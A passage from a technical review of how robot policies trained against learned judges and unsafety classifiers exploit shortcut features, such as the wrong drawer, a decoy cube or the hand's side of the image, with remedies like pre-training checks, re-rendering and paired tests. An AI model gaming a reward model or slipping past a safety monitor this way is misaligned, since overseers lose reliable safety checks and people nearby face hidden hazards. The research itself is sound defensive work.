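That figure averages over two very different groups of failures. Against the 352 other failures, the AUC was 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.539, or barely better than guessing. If S stands for successes, W for wrong-drawer failures and N for other failures, the overall figure is their weighted average:

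$$\text{AUC}=\frac{n_W\,\text{AUC}_{S,W}+n_N\,\text{AUC}_{S,N}}{n_W+n_N}=\frac{72(0.539)+352(0.914)}{424}=0.850$$

The 352 easy failures account for most of the overall AUC, which would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success.

In medical imaging this problem is called *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so it correlates with the condition, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had one. The network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk. Because it judged a kind of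 danger, this network is closer to an unsafety classifier than Robometer is.

Separate figures for each group would reveal such errors, but someone has to think of the groups first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this one because a radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes. Automatic clustering of the network's internal features also separated the drains fairly well, though it did not split a second dataset usefully. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting test data by recorded attributes misses any group that nobody recorded. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), training methods that protect the worst-performing group typically assume the groups can be identified.

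Task success, the other usual check, also rose during training. By the reweighting formula, weak optimization increases the frequency of behavior that scores above the policy's average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common while other failures became less common. For wrong-drawer failures to increase, the judge only had to score them higher than the fumbling that made up most of the starting policy's behavior.

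To find out why the wrong drawer scored so well, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same images again. With "pick up the cup", average scores for every outcome fell below 0.02, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", however, runs that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while runs that opened the top drawer, previously the wrong one, averaged 0.602. Robometer responds much more to whether a drawer opens than to which drawer it is. Its training may be part of the reason, because a judge can reject most videos of a different task without identifying the object in the instruction. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene.

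Stronger optimization can also reduce task success. In a simpler set of experiments, training left the policy network fixed and only chose which of 24 random inputs to feed it. Each input leads to a different motion. With one training algorithm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 runs in one repetition and from 14 to 53 in another, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. These experiments used the policy that had already been trained against learned judges, and Robometer scored that policy's wrong-drawer failures somewhat higher than its successes. An engineer would notice such a large drop in successes. The increase in wrong-drawer failures is easiest to miss under moderate optimization, when training can still turn many other failures into successes.

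### Three predictions about stacking

In the second task, the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube is nearby. The decoy is either almost the same red or clearly blue. A wrong-object failure is a stable stack made with the decoy. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position. After the researchers swapped the cubes, 78% used the cube in that same position.

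With the near-red decoy, Robometer also scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube the arm had used. Starting position is irrelevant to whether the arm stacked the right cube, so it is a shortcut feature here. Whether it does harm depends on which cube starts in the second position.

Before training, Luo and colleagues used these scores to make a prediction for each of three placements. They compared the score for decoy stacks with the score for target stacks, rather than with the score for all runs, because a decoy stack mainly replaces a target stack.

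| Target's position | Decoy | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, target stacks | Predicted increase in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first placement, training on true success reduced decoy stacks by 20.3 points, and the decoy-stack rate after training with Robometer was 68.8 points higher than after training on true success. In the other two placements, training with Robometer eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%. The judge and starting policy were the same each time, so whether training with Robometer helped or hurt depended on where the cubes stood.

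The third placement is the most informative because predicting its result correctly required knowing which choices the policy could make separately. For the near-red decoy, the positions and scores are the same as in the first placement, so a prediction for that color alone would have been an increase. But the policy chooses much the same position whatever the decoy's color, and Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy very low scores. Averaged over both colors, the target's position scored higher than the decoy's, and training moved the policy to the target's position for both.

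### Checking a judge before training

Luo and colleagues tested a check of the kind suggested earlier for the cutting arm, which uses only the starting policy:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation conditions.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the judge.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the runs they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

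In the drawer task, the comparison group is all runs, because a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other kind of run. In stacking, the comparison group is the target stacks. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, and a person can label that many from video when no simulator is available. The check was right in all nine studies where the researchers fine-tuned the policy network, and they made the prediction before training in seven of them. On videos of the physical arm's starting policy, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 and all trials averaged 0.10, so the check would have given a warning there too.

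AUC is a poor substitute for this comparison. Across the simpler drawer experiments with Robometer, the measured increase had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the average score of wrong-drawer failures and that of all runs, but only 0.10 with the AUC for successes against wrong-drawer failures.

The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. When the researchers reweighted the starting policy's drawer runs to match the reward gain from training, the formula predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-drawer failures, while the eight Robometer runs averaged a 10.2-point increase. The formula leaves out new behavior created by fine-tuning. The evidence covers only two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The second step has the same weakness as the X-ray study, because an engineer who has not thought of wrong-drawer failures won't label them.

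### Scoring images with the other objects put back

A wrong-drawer failure scores well because the upper drawer visibly moves, so Luo and colleagues removed that movement from the judge's images. After each run, they copied the simulator's final state, reset every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. If the arm had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed an unchanged cabinet. The unmodified Robometer then scored these images, and it needed no new labels.

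On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that these failures would not increase. After training, they had risen from 14% to 16%, about the same as with true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had produced 69% decoy stacks, three training runs with the new images ended with no decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

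The policies trained this way also had fewer wrong-drawer failures on the Franka arm, at 10.8% of 120 trials compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. Their success rate, 18.3%, was about the same as that of the ordinary policies. These trials came after the main hardware study, so trials from the two groups were not interleaved in random order.

To check whether rendering the images a second time changed the scores by itself, the researchers rendered the final state again without putting anything back. Wrong-object failures increased on both tasks, so putting the objects back made the difference.

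Several simpler repairs failed. Setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved did not work on the drawer task, because successful runs also nudge the other drawers. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction ranked most wrong-drawer failures above successes. Stopping training earlier reduced the increase but did not eliminate it. For the policy previously trained against judges, the increase grew from 0.7 points at the 10th round to 3.8 at the 40th.

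Starting from the same policy, the researchers multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a small success classifier trained on 384 runs labeled with their true outcomes. Success rose by 15.5 points instead of 8.4, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Robometer's score gave no measurable benefit over using the small classifier alone.

Putting objects back requires a simulator that can reset and redraw the scene. The policies can then run on a real robot, as they did here, but a robot that learns entirely from real camera images cannot use the method.

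### What would carry over to an unsafety classifier

Neither paper tested a model that judges danger, so applying these results to one is an inference. Liang and colleagues state that Robometer is not trained to predict safety-critical states, and they suggest adding an output trained on safety labels to predict them. That output would probably start from the same internal features. If those features represent "a drawer opened" better than "this drawer opened", they may also represent "the knife is cutting" better than "the knife is next to the hand".

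For the cutting arm, the equivalent of the wrong drawer is the cut with the wrist turned, which finishes the job and looks safe even though the blade is at the hand. Overall AUC would also obscure this failure. In the earlier example, visible hazards made up 55% of the initial behavior and missed hazards 5%. The AUC was 1 for the visible hazards and 0.5 for the missed hazards, which the classifier scored exactly like the safe detours. The AUC for all hazards together was (55 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 60, or 0.96.

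As in stacking, the prediction depends on which runs are compared. Suppose the arm has to fix its wrist angle before it knows whether anyone will reach in. With a hand near, r − 2ĉ is 0.7 for a turned wrist and −0.8 for a straight one. Suppose that with no hand near, it is 0.6 for turned and 0.8 for straight. If a hand is near in a tenth of runs, the turned wrist averages 0.61 and the straight wrist 0.64, so training should favor the straight wrist. If a hand is near in a fifth of runs, the averages are 0.62 and 0.48, so training should favor the turned wrist. A check using only runs with a hand near would predict more missed hazards in both cases.

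With a cost budget, the penalty weight λ changes during training, and the engineer doesn't know its values beforehand. Robometer's score was the whole reward, so one comparison was enough, but for the arm the engineer would have to repeat the comparison over a range of λ. In the earlier example, the missed hazard's advantage over the average run is 0.145 + 0.44λ, which is positive for every λ. If the turned-wrist cut received a task reward of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the advantage would be −0.425 + 0.44λ, which is positive only when λ is above about 0.97. With the budget from that example, λ would settle at 0.75, too low for training to favor the missed hazard. But λ can rise well above its final value while the policy is still over budget, and training could then favor missed hazards that it would not favor at the final value.

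Constraining missed hazards directly would avoid this. Shapira and colleagues derive a constraint of this kind for language models, the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with users' false beliefs from increasing. Such a constraint requires detecting the unwanted behavior during training. For the arm, that means independently measuring the distance between blade and hand, and an engineer who can do that could use the measurement as the cost in the first place.

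Re-rendering would need the most care, because any object in the scene can affect safety, even one that doesn't affect whether the task succeeds, such as the other drawers when the instruction is to open the middle one. If the arm knocks over a pan of hot oil while cutting meat, putting every unnamed object back would set the pan upright before the classifier scored the scene. For an unsafety classifier, the engineer should instead reset the cue and leave all the objects where they ended up, for example by rendering the scene from a fixed camera position regardless of how the wrist moved. That works only for cues the engineer has already identified.

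## Tests of ways to remove or withstand shortcut features

Resetting the other objects fixed the model that judged the drawer task because the engineers knew which objects to reset. Other remedies either don't require knowing the cue in advance or are meant to find it. Some change what the classifier learns, and others limit what the policy can do with a flawed score. Rendering from several cameras, as in the Stanford reaching project, makes it harder for the policy to exploit a single view. Few of the tests used a model that judges danger.

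### Searching for the inputs that matter

One approach is to identify the inputs that determine the label and hide the rest. De Haan and colleagues did this for policies that imitate an expert. They added the expert's previous action to the observation in five simulated tasks, including a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. The previous action often predicts the next one, so the imitator learned to rely on it.

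If an observation has n separate features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. A mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, represents each set. The search works as follows:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations, drawing a new random mask each time. The network receives the masked observation and the mask, so it contains a policy for every mask.
2. Draw a mask, run its policy for an episode and record the total reward.
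3. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from the mask, with one weight in w for each feature.
4. Draw the next mask with a probability that favors features with high weights, and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the most probable mask.

The probability in step 4 is

$$p(G)\propto e^{\langle w,G\rangle}$$

With 30 features there are over a billion masks, but the linear model has to estimate only 30 weights and a constant.

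On the hill and hopping tasks, the search found the true causes. After tens of episodes, its reward approached that of an imitator that had never received the previous action. A second version queries the expert instead of using the reward. It collects the situations in which differently masked policies disagree most, gets the expert's action for each, and keeps the mask that best predicts those actions. This improved results on both tasks with few queries but did not work on the Atari games.

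To adapt the first version to an unsafety classifier, an engineer would have to train a policy under each masked classifier and measure each policy's true cost. Using predicted cost instead would favor masks that make hazards look safe. The second version would take less work, because a contact sensor could label the images on which the masked classifiers disagree.

Both versions need features that the mask can separate. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the hill task's three inputs so that each was a mixture, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with episodes and from −140 to −165 with questions. For the Atari games, they first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In an image of the cutting table, one number might combine which side the hand is on with its distance from the blade, and masking that number would remove both.

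*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the system's starting state instead of using rewards or questions. On two simple simulated tasks, its masked policy performed nearly as well as a policy whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. This work also concerns imitation, where the expert's behavior supplies the labels.

### Features with a stable relation to the label

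If a feature determines the hazard, its relation to the label should be the same at every table. Invariant risk minimization uses this idea to penalize shortcuts. Let f be the classifier's raw output before conversion to a probability, and let Lᵉ be its prediction error in setting e. Training minimizes

$$\sum_e\left[L^e(f)+\eta\left(\left.\frac{\partial L^e(wf)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

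where η sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative asks whether the error in a setting would fall if all outputs were scaled up or down. If it would, the output's relation to the label is different there, and the classifier pays a penalty.

Suppose a classifier uses only the hand's side, which matches the label 98% of the time at the first table. Its best raw output is 3.89 for the left and −3.89 for the right. At a table where the side matches the label with frequency p, the derivative is 3.89(0.98 − p). If p is 0.60 at a second table, the penalty, which is the squared derivative, is 2.19 there, so training discourages the shortcut. If the same person stages the examples at both tables and p is 0.98 again, the penalty is zero and the classifier keeps the shortcut.

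Ovinnikov and Buhmann applied this penalty to adversarial imitation, which trains a judge to distinguish the policy's behavior from an expert's. They assume the data come from different settings, such as different experts or earlier versions of the policy. In a simple navigation task, they varied an intermediate goal between experts and tested 32 combinations of judge, penalty strength and number of judge updates. They report a consistent benefit, but in their table the penalty improved the average reward in only 16 of the 32.

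The method did better on simulated walking robots when the algorithm reused data from earlier policies. With one type of judge, it raised the average reward from 2,163 to 4,291 for a four-legged robot and from 942 to 2,353 for a running one, but an ordinary penalty that only smooths the judge raised them to 3,292 and 1,983. More than half of each gain may therefore come from restraining the judge in general rather than from finding stable features.

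Even a feature that is stable in all the recorded settings can fail under a new policy. For example, the side of the image where a hand appears might match the hazard at ten tables because no robot there had learned to turn its camera.

### Examples that break the correlation

An engineer can also collect examples in which the cue and the label no longer occur together. Xing and colleagues tested this on the real robot arm that had learned to choose its task from the camera's viewpoint. They added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. They also tried redrawing each original scene from the other viewpoint with an image generator.

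| Training data | Degree of shortcut use | Success with viewpoints exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object | 0 | 75% |
| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked even though no demonstrations showed the two original tasks from exchanged viewpoints. Training on one task from both viewpoints was apparently enough to stop the policy from using viewpoint to choose the task. In another test on a real arm, swapping objects between images reduced the degree of shortcut use from 0.8 to 0.25, but the same approach in simulation only reduced it from 1.0 to 0.68.

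Adding variety can also make the problem worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success with swapped viewpoints dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the exact task.

Their theory shows why overlap matters. Suppose two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no tasks, and within each dataset viewpoint and task are independent. If C is the sum of the four entropies of viewpoint and task within the datasets, in bits, the normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task is

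$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

More variety within the datasets raises C and lowers this measure, but the unnormalized mutual information stays at exactly one bit because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset an image came from. Only overlap between the datasets can reduce the mutual information. In their experiments, variety within datasets also helped, perhaps because it makes the shortcut harder to learn.

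These policies imitate demonstrations. For an unsafety classifier, the corresponding data would show hands on both sides of the image, with the blade both near and far away. Adding data from ten more people who each stage hazards from their own preferred side would not be enough.

When labels are expensive, an algorithm can choose which examples people label. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) trained preference models on six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples whenever the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, so a model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

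The method keeps a range of plausible judges and picks the recording whose place in a ranking, once known, would most reduce uncertainty about which judge is right. A person compares it with recordings already ranked until its place is clear. Without ties or errors, about 130 comparisons are enough to rank 32 recordings, and the ranking supplies labels for all 496 pairs.

With the same number of comparisons, the average return rose from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty grid and from 8.7 to 17.7 in one with lava. All methods did badly on a task with doors. Choosing uncertain pairs one at a time, without the ranking, did worse than the standard method on four of the six tasks. Chen and colleagues call their statistical evidence "not particularly strong" because each result averages five runs. The method only ranks existing recordings, so if the agent never stops away from the goal in any of them, no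 choice of comparisons can show that still water is irrelevant.

### Retraining on the policy's own missed hazards

A policy trained against a classifier can produce the missing examples. The engineer runs the policy, measures the true hazard with an independent sensor, adds the labeled images to the training data, retrains the classifier and continues training the policy.

Adversarial imitation already contains a loop of this kind. In each round of Ovinnikov and Buhmann's algorithm, the judge learns from the current policy's behavior, and then the policy learns from the judge. But the judge's labels show only whether the behavior came from the expert or the policy. An unsafety classifier trained with everything the policy did labeled as hazardous would learn to flag safe detours too, so its labels have to come from measurements.

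A classifier trained on correct labels may still not learn the hazard. Suppose the cutting arm's data contain 500 hazardous and 500 safe images, all with the arm's wrist straight, and the side the hand is on matches the label in 98% of them. The policy then learns to turn the arm's wrist, and the engineer adds 500 images of hazards the classifier missed, all with the wrist turned and the hand on the right.

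The old rule, "hand on the left", is now only 65% accurate. The rule "hand on the left or wrist turned" is 98.7% accurate, slightly more than the old rule was on the old data, but it still ignores the distance between blade and hand. The policy can defeat it by moving the camera sideways while keeping the wrist straight. The new shortcut appears because the wrist is turned in the data only when there is a hazard.

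Adding 500 safe images with a turned wrist and the hand on the right would reduce the new rule's accuracy to 74%. Each missed hazard should therefore be added to the data with a safe scene that has the same cue. This removes the known shortcuts, but a network might then rely on shadows or the angle of the elbow.

Evidence that retraining helps is mixed. Tien and colleagues' policies still performed poorly through 50 rounds of new preference labels. Chirra and colleagues trained policies with a learned danger score and repeated relabeling. Those policies stayed close to their true limits, but their inputs contained few misleading cues. This loop of relabeling and retraining also requires hazards to happen, so the cutting arm would have to practice on a dummy hand.

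### Keeping the robot in familiar situations

An engineer can keep the policy away from situations the classifier was not trained on, rather than correct the classifier. The divergence penalty does this by discouraging changes in the policy's actions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter that treats unfamiliar situations as failures.

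Like the filter in the hot-plate simulation, it uses a world model and a failure classifier ℓ(z). Several networks also learn to predict the next representation from the current one and the proposed action. Each network estimates how noisy the outcome is. If the networks disagree by more than this noise explains, the action is probably unlike the training data. With u as this disagreement, the filter uses

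$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\,\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$$

in place of ℓ(z), where κ is a positive constant. Once u exceeds the threshold ε, the result is negative and the situation counts as a failure. The researchers set ε with recordings kept out of training, so that the filter rarely rejects familiar motions.

In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

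| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar actions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Same, without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

An uncertainty-aware filter, which treats unfamiliar actions as failures, reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter but intervened five times as often. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower when a real robot arm played Jenga, and the uncertainty-aware filter again had fewer failures.

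This filter could stop the cutting arm from turning its wrist to an angle that never occurred in training. It would probably not stop a policy that used a familiar wrist angle and approached from the other side, so that the hand appeared on the right. The networks' predictions of what happens next may agree, while the failure classifier still gives the scene a safe score because the hand is on the right. Disagreement measures whether the world model can predict the scene, so it would not detect the classifier's error. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations.

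In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to a car simulation that made the car 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement among the filter's networks stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The same filter was also tested on a simulated arm that had to avoid toppling a vase. After changes to the world model's timing and observations, it had the fewest failures of the methods tested but often stalled.

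Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next observation. When recent errors are large, it widens the range of possible situations it covers and acts on the least safe one. Cao and Bansal tested it on a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a trash can, and gave the world model outdated images. Of the throws that would otherwise have missed, their filter rescued twice as many as the best competing filter.

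This method detects wrong predictions, but correlate manipulation can occur without one. If the world model correctly predicts that turning the wrist moves the hand to the right of the image, the prediction error is zero and the filter does not become more cautious. Restricting a policy to familiar or predictable scenes therefore reduces the number of cues it can exploit, but it can still exploit cues that vary in ordinary use.

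### Policies trained with exchanged features

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained policies that are themselves less likely to depend on shortcuts. In one of their eight simulated tasks, a car meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. An ordinary policy learns to drive by brightness and does badly when the pattern changes.

During training, their algorithm takes a recorded state, picks one feature i at random and replaces its value with that from another state. It chooses the other state k that maximizes

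$$\frac{(s^i-s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}(s^j-s_k^j)^2}$$

so the chosen feature changes a lot while the rest of the state is as similar as possible. This might produce a bright scene with light traffic. A second network, which learns which features affect which others, then predicts the next state and the reward.

Rewards are scaled so that an ordinary policy earns 1 under the original conditions. After the correlations changed, the ordinary policy averaged 0.40 across the eight tasks, while the new method averaged 0.91. Under the original conditions, the new method averaged 0.975. Methods that added random noise to the state often did no better than ordinary training. The new method worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of the data, but above 80% the policy became too cautious and did badly everywhere.

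The reward came from the task, not a learned judge, so these experiments do not test whether a policy exploits a classifier. A policy that ignores misleading cues when it decides how to cut can still learn to turn the camera if doing so lowers its penalty. The exchange might be more useful for training the classifier, with the measured hazard label kept fixed. Ding and colleagues warn that exchanges can also break real causal links, and they tested only short lists of state features. Moving a hand to the other side of an image may change its distance from the blade and make the old label wrong.

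### Keeping safety information in the representation

Better labels cannot help a classifier if its input no longer contains the hazard. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to build a filter in the maze simulation where the world model no longer represented a block. The first puts a classifier on the unchanged world model. The second also trains the world model to predict the safety labels. The third trains a separate image encoder on the safety labels alone, and only the planner uses the world model.

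They compare the representations by grouping similar representations and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to reject every recorded hazard. The deployed filters make finer distinctions, and each had a target of missing 2% of hazards.

| Design | Overlap | Hazards from the block missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
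|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model unchanged | 96–97% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. Collisions with walls fell from 37% of episodes to 6%, and collisions with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The filter on the unchanged world model reduced wall collisions further, to 1%, but it stopped the planner in most episodes. Training the world model with the labels made little difference, perhaps because the model was still also trained to predict the next representation.

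These filters classified danger, but the experiment tested the effect of lost information, not shortcuts. The researchers placed the block at random, so no misleading cue in the data correlated with its position. An encoder trained only on safety labels keeps whatever predicts them. With the staged images of the cutting arm, training would favor keeping which side the hand was on and discarding the gap.

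Mootz and colleagues, in the paper that proved that some hazards escape every monitor, also give conditions under which a filter's estimate says something about the physical system. Let h be the true safety of a state, which is negative in a failure, and let φ be the filter's estimate from the representation. For each representation they choose a reference state whose true safety is at least φ. The *fiber defect* D is the furthest that true safety can fall below this reference among reachable states with the same representation. Then

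$$h\;\ge\;\varphi-D$$

A filter that keeps φ above D is therefore safe, though keeping it there requires an extra margin for model errors. D is finite if the quantities missing from the representation settle on their own and safety changes only gradually with them. For linear systems, under some further conditions, D is finite exactly when safety does not depend on a missing quantity that grows on its own.

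They illustrated this with a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track extending two meters either side of its center. They trained 30 ordinary encoders and 30 that also had to make the cart's position recoverable. The extra requirement reduced the median estimate of D from 0.803 to 0.032. Since h is 1 minus half the cart's distance from the center in meters, these estimates mean that the distance can vary unnoticed by 1.6 m with the ordinary encoders and by 6 cm with the others.

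The estimated bound left a usable range of safe positions for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra requirement, and for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that kept the cart on the track. All 30 encoders with the extra requirement also kept the cart on the track, so the two groups differed in what the theory could support, not in how safely the carts behaved. The encoders received the physical state instead of images. The accuracy of the world model did not show which encoders had a usable bound.

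For the cutting arm, the classifier could similarly be required to estimate the gap between blade and hand in centimeters. An external sensor would measure the actual gap during training and, as with infrared supervision, wouldn't be needed afterward. This requirement may discourage shortcuts, because which side the hand is on can predict a yes-or-no label 98% of the time but can't distinguish a gap of 5 cm from one of 40 cm. A policy might still find cues that distort the estimated distance.

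### Testing the cue and the hazard in pairs

None of these remedies guarantees that the classifier responds to the hazard, so the engineer has to test it. The engineer can run the two comparisons from the image tests on the physical robot:

1. List the cues that the robot can change, and add any that changed noticeably while a policy trained against the classifier.
2. Fix the physical hazard, such as a dummy hand touching a stationary blade, and vary one cue at a time. The score should hardly change.
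3. Fix the cue and move the dummy hand away from the blade. The score should fall from unsafe to safe.
4. Repeat both comparisons for different hazards, backgrounds and combinations of cues, using an independent sensor to confirm the hazard each time.

Suppose the cutting arm's classifier gives these scores, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Hand on the left | Hand on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Blade at the hand | 0.90 | 0.40 |
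| Blade 40 cm away | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Moving the blade away lowers the score on both sides, so the classifier does respond to the hazard. If the engineer tested only with the hand on the left, it would pass. But it misses the hazard when the hand is on the right, and no other threshold can fix this, because that hazard scores lower than the safe scene on the left. For one threshold to work with every tested cue x, the scores must satisfy

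$$\min_x \hat c(g_{\text{hazard}},x)\;>\;\max_x \hat c(g_{\text{safe}},x)$$

where g is the gap between blade and hand.

The third step can by itself show that a classifier no longer detects the hazard. Mootz and colleagues tested their maze filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder decided correctly on both scenes in 86% of pairs. The second step would require keeping the ball and block where they are and changing something irrelevant, such as the color of the floor.

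The second step alone is not enough either, because a classifier that gives every image the same score would pass it. Showing that the error rate is low also takes many pairs. If a classifier makes no errors on 60 independently chosen pairs, its true error rate on such pairs could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs without an error.

A trained policy may also find combinations of cues that the engineer did not think to test. The engineer should therefore take scenes from the policy's low-scoring runs, reconstruct them with the dummy hand and reset the suspected cue, as in the proposed wax experiment. After retraining the classifier on those scenes, the engineer needs a new set of pairs, because the next policy will train against a different score.
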